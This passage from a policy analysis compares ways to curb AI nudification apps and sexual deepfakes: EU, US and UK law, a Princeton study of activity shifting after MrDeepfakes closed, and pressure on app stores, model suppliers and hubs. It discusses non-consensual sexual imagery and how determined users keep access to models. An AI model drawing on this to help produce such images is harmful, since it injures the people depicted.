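The ban's requirements for volunteers are much less clear. The open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices, so publishing the code of a nudification app doesn't make it legal. But ComfyUI can also produce nudified pictures, and its maintainers can't prevent that in copies people run at home. An adapter on its own may not count as an "AI system", because it does nothing without a model and a program. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according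 to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). If the final version requires general tools to have safeguards that users cannot remove, volunteers would have no way to comply.

The United States has mainly regulated publication. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban the tools that make them. Minnesota legislators proposed a state ban in 2025, and San Francisco's city attorney used existing law to sue the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024. By June 2025, ten of those sites were offline or closed to Californians. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found 181 nudification sites in March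 2026, so suing operators one at a time is unlikely to keep up with new ones.

Britain has gone further than the United States against people who make sexual deepfakes. Sharing them was already an offence in England and Wales, and creating one, or asking someone else to, became an offence in February 2026. In December 2025 the government also announced that it would ban tools for making them.

### What happened after the Take It Down Act

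*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* is the most careful study of what such laws do, and its results are discouraging. Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton studied three websites where people share sexual deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site of this kind, closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers combined each website's other pornographic sections into a comparison group whose activity had matched the deepfake section's before the vote, then followed both for 23 weeks.

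Deepfake activity rose above the comparison on all three sites. One large forum gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week. The extra posts totaled about 17,000 over 23 weeks, more than a third of what MrDeepfakes received in seven years. 4chan's request board gained about 3,300 posts a week, and 86% of 1,000 sampled threads there were requests for fakes.

But the study provides little evidence about whether the Act works, because it ended in September 2025, about eight months before platforms had to start removing images. Some of the rise must come from former MrDeepfakes users looking for another site, and the large forum's activity had begun to climb in March, before the vote. 4chan was also offline for much of April, which makes its earlier trend harder to interpret. AI tools were improving at the same time, which would have increased activity in the deepfake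 sections more than in the ordinary pornography they were compared with.

The study shows that closing one big site and announcing a law did not reduce the activity. MrDeepfakes itself had opened within a week of Reddit's ban on its main deepfake forum in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention a similar case from that year, when two large sex-advertising sites closed as Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, foreign sites had more advertisements and visitors.

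### App stores, advertisers and suppliers

Many customers find nudification services through larger companies' app stores and advertisements. After a watchdog drew attention to such apps in Apple's and Google's stores in January 2026, the two companies removed dozens of them. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind one app, which had kept buying advertisements on Facebook and Instagram after Meta took earlier ones down. Both responses followed outside pressure, although the companies' rules already forbade the apps or advertisements.

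Services also need someone to run the models. In 2023 the company OctoML generated the images for Civitai's website. 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of these "could be categorized as child pornography", and the two companies soon announced new measures against abuse. This kind of business has since grown. Wang and colleagues found that one supplier, Runware, let other companies' websites and programs use 3,928 of the models in their study without downloading them.

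A model's developer also has some influence over hosted services. Licence terms mostly get lost as hobbyists pass models around, but a well-known company has to take them seriously. When Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025, Civitai stopped offering Stability's core models in its online generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). People who had already downloaded the models could go on using them.

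Cutting off money or advertising rarely closes a service for good. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which sites replaced mainstream advertisers with fringe ones and moved payments to cryptocurrency, as Civitai did for a while. These alternatives probably bring in fewer customers, since many casual visitors don't own cryptocurrency, but nobody seems to have measured the loss.

### Individual users

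Criminal law is the only measure here that applies to someone who makes a deepfake at home with files they already have. It also barely affects lawful uses, because it punishes abuse rather than restricting the tool. The US Act applies when the person publishes the image, whereas British law applies as soon as they make it. The EU's ban refers to "use", but the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so their liability depends on national law. A separate EU directive requires member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027.

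Enforcement is difficult because the police need a complaint, a name and an offender they can reach, while many users are anonymous or live abroad, and a victim may never learn that a picture exists. Prosecution is most feasible when the victim can identify the offender as a classmate, colleague or former partner, and such cases seem to be a growing share. On some sites, a few accounts make a large share of the images, so even a small number of prosecutions could matter if they reached the people behind those accounts.

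### Comparing the steps

The steps differ in how many people or companies have to comply, in how easily users can go elsewhere and in how much lawful use would disappear:

| Step | Who has to comply | Where users can go instead | Lawful use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | About eight large sites | Archives and smaller hubs, within days | Satire, fan art and pictures of people who agreed |
| Tool makers | A few volunteer projects | Their own copy of the code, at once | Nearly all, if the tool disappears |
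| Nudification services | At least 181 sites and their suppliers | Another site, or software at home for those who can set it up | Almost none |
| Payment firms, app stores and advertisers | A handful of companies | Cryptocurrency, fringe advertisers, the open web | Legal adult content, if the firms' rules are broad |
| Individual users | Potentially millions of people | Nowhere, unless they hide or live abroad | Almost none |

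Tool makers are the worst target for regulation. There are few of them, but anyone can copy their code, and a rule that drove them away would hurt far more people than it stopped from misusing the tools. Nudification services seem to be the best target, because hardly anyone needs one for a lawful purpose and most customers could not easily make the images themselves. There are too many of these sites to pursue individually, so rules against them need the help of payment firms, app stores and suppliers, which are few. These companies can avoid blocking legal material if they act against nudification services rather than adult content in general.

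### Does pressure push people somewhere worse?

Members of r/LocalLLaMA and others object that pressure on large hubs drives users to sites with fewer rules. Civitai reviewed uploads and answered complaints, though imperfectly, while CivArchive publishes neither a content policy nor a way to request removals. Makers of legal adult art also lose a moderated place to post their work.

The usual reply is that every extra step makes some people give up, just as difficult installation does. Those who remain are the most determined and will probably make more than their share of the images, so the number of images should fall by less than the number of people.

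The evidence supports the objection for committed users. They saved thousands of models within weeks, and the forums they use grew after MrDeepfakes closed. Nobody has shown that Civitai's ban reduced the number of deepfakes.

Restricting hosted services seems to deter casual users, and the main evidence is Grok. Requests on X to undress women fell sharply after X restricted the feature in January 2026. Some of those users may have gone to nudification sites, and fading news coverage may explain part of the drop. But someone who asks a chatbot to undress a stranger because it takes one public reply is unlikely to install ComfyUI, find an archived adapter and learn to use both. Casual users are also the larger group, since nudification sites get tens of millions of visits a month and the forums have thousands of contributors. Pressure on hosted services is therefore worth the displacement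 it causes. The case for pressuring hubs is weaker, because the people who download adapters are the most able to find them elsewhere.
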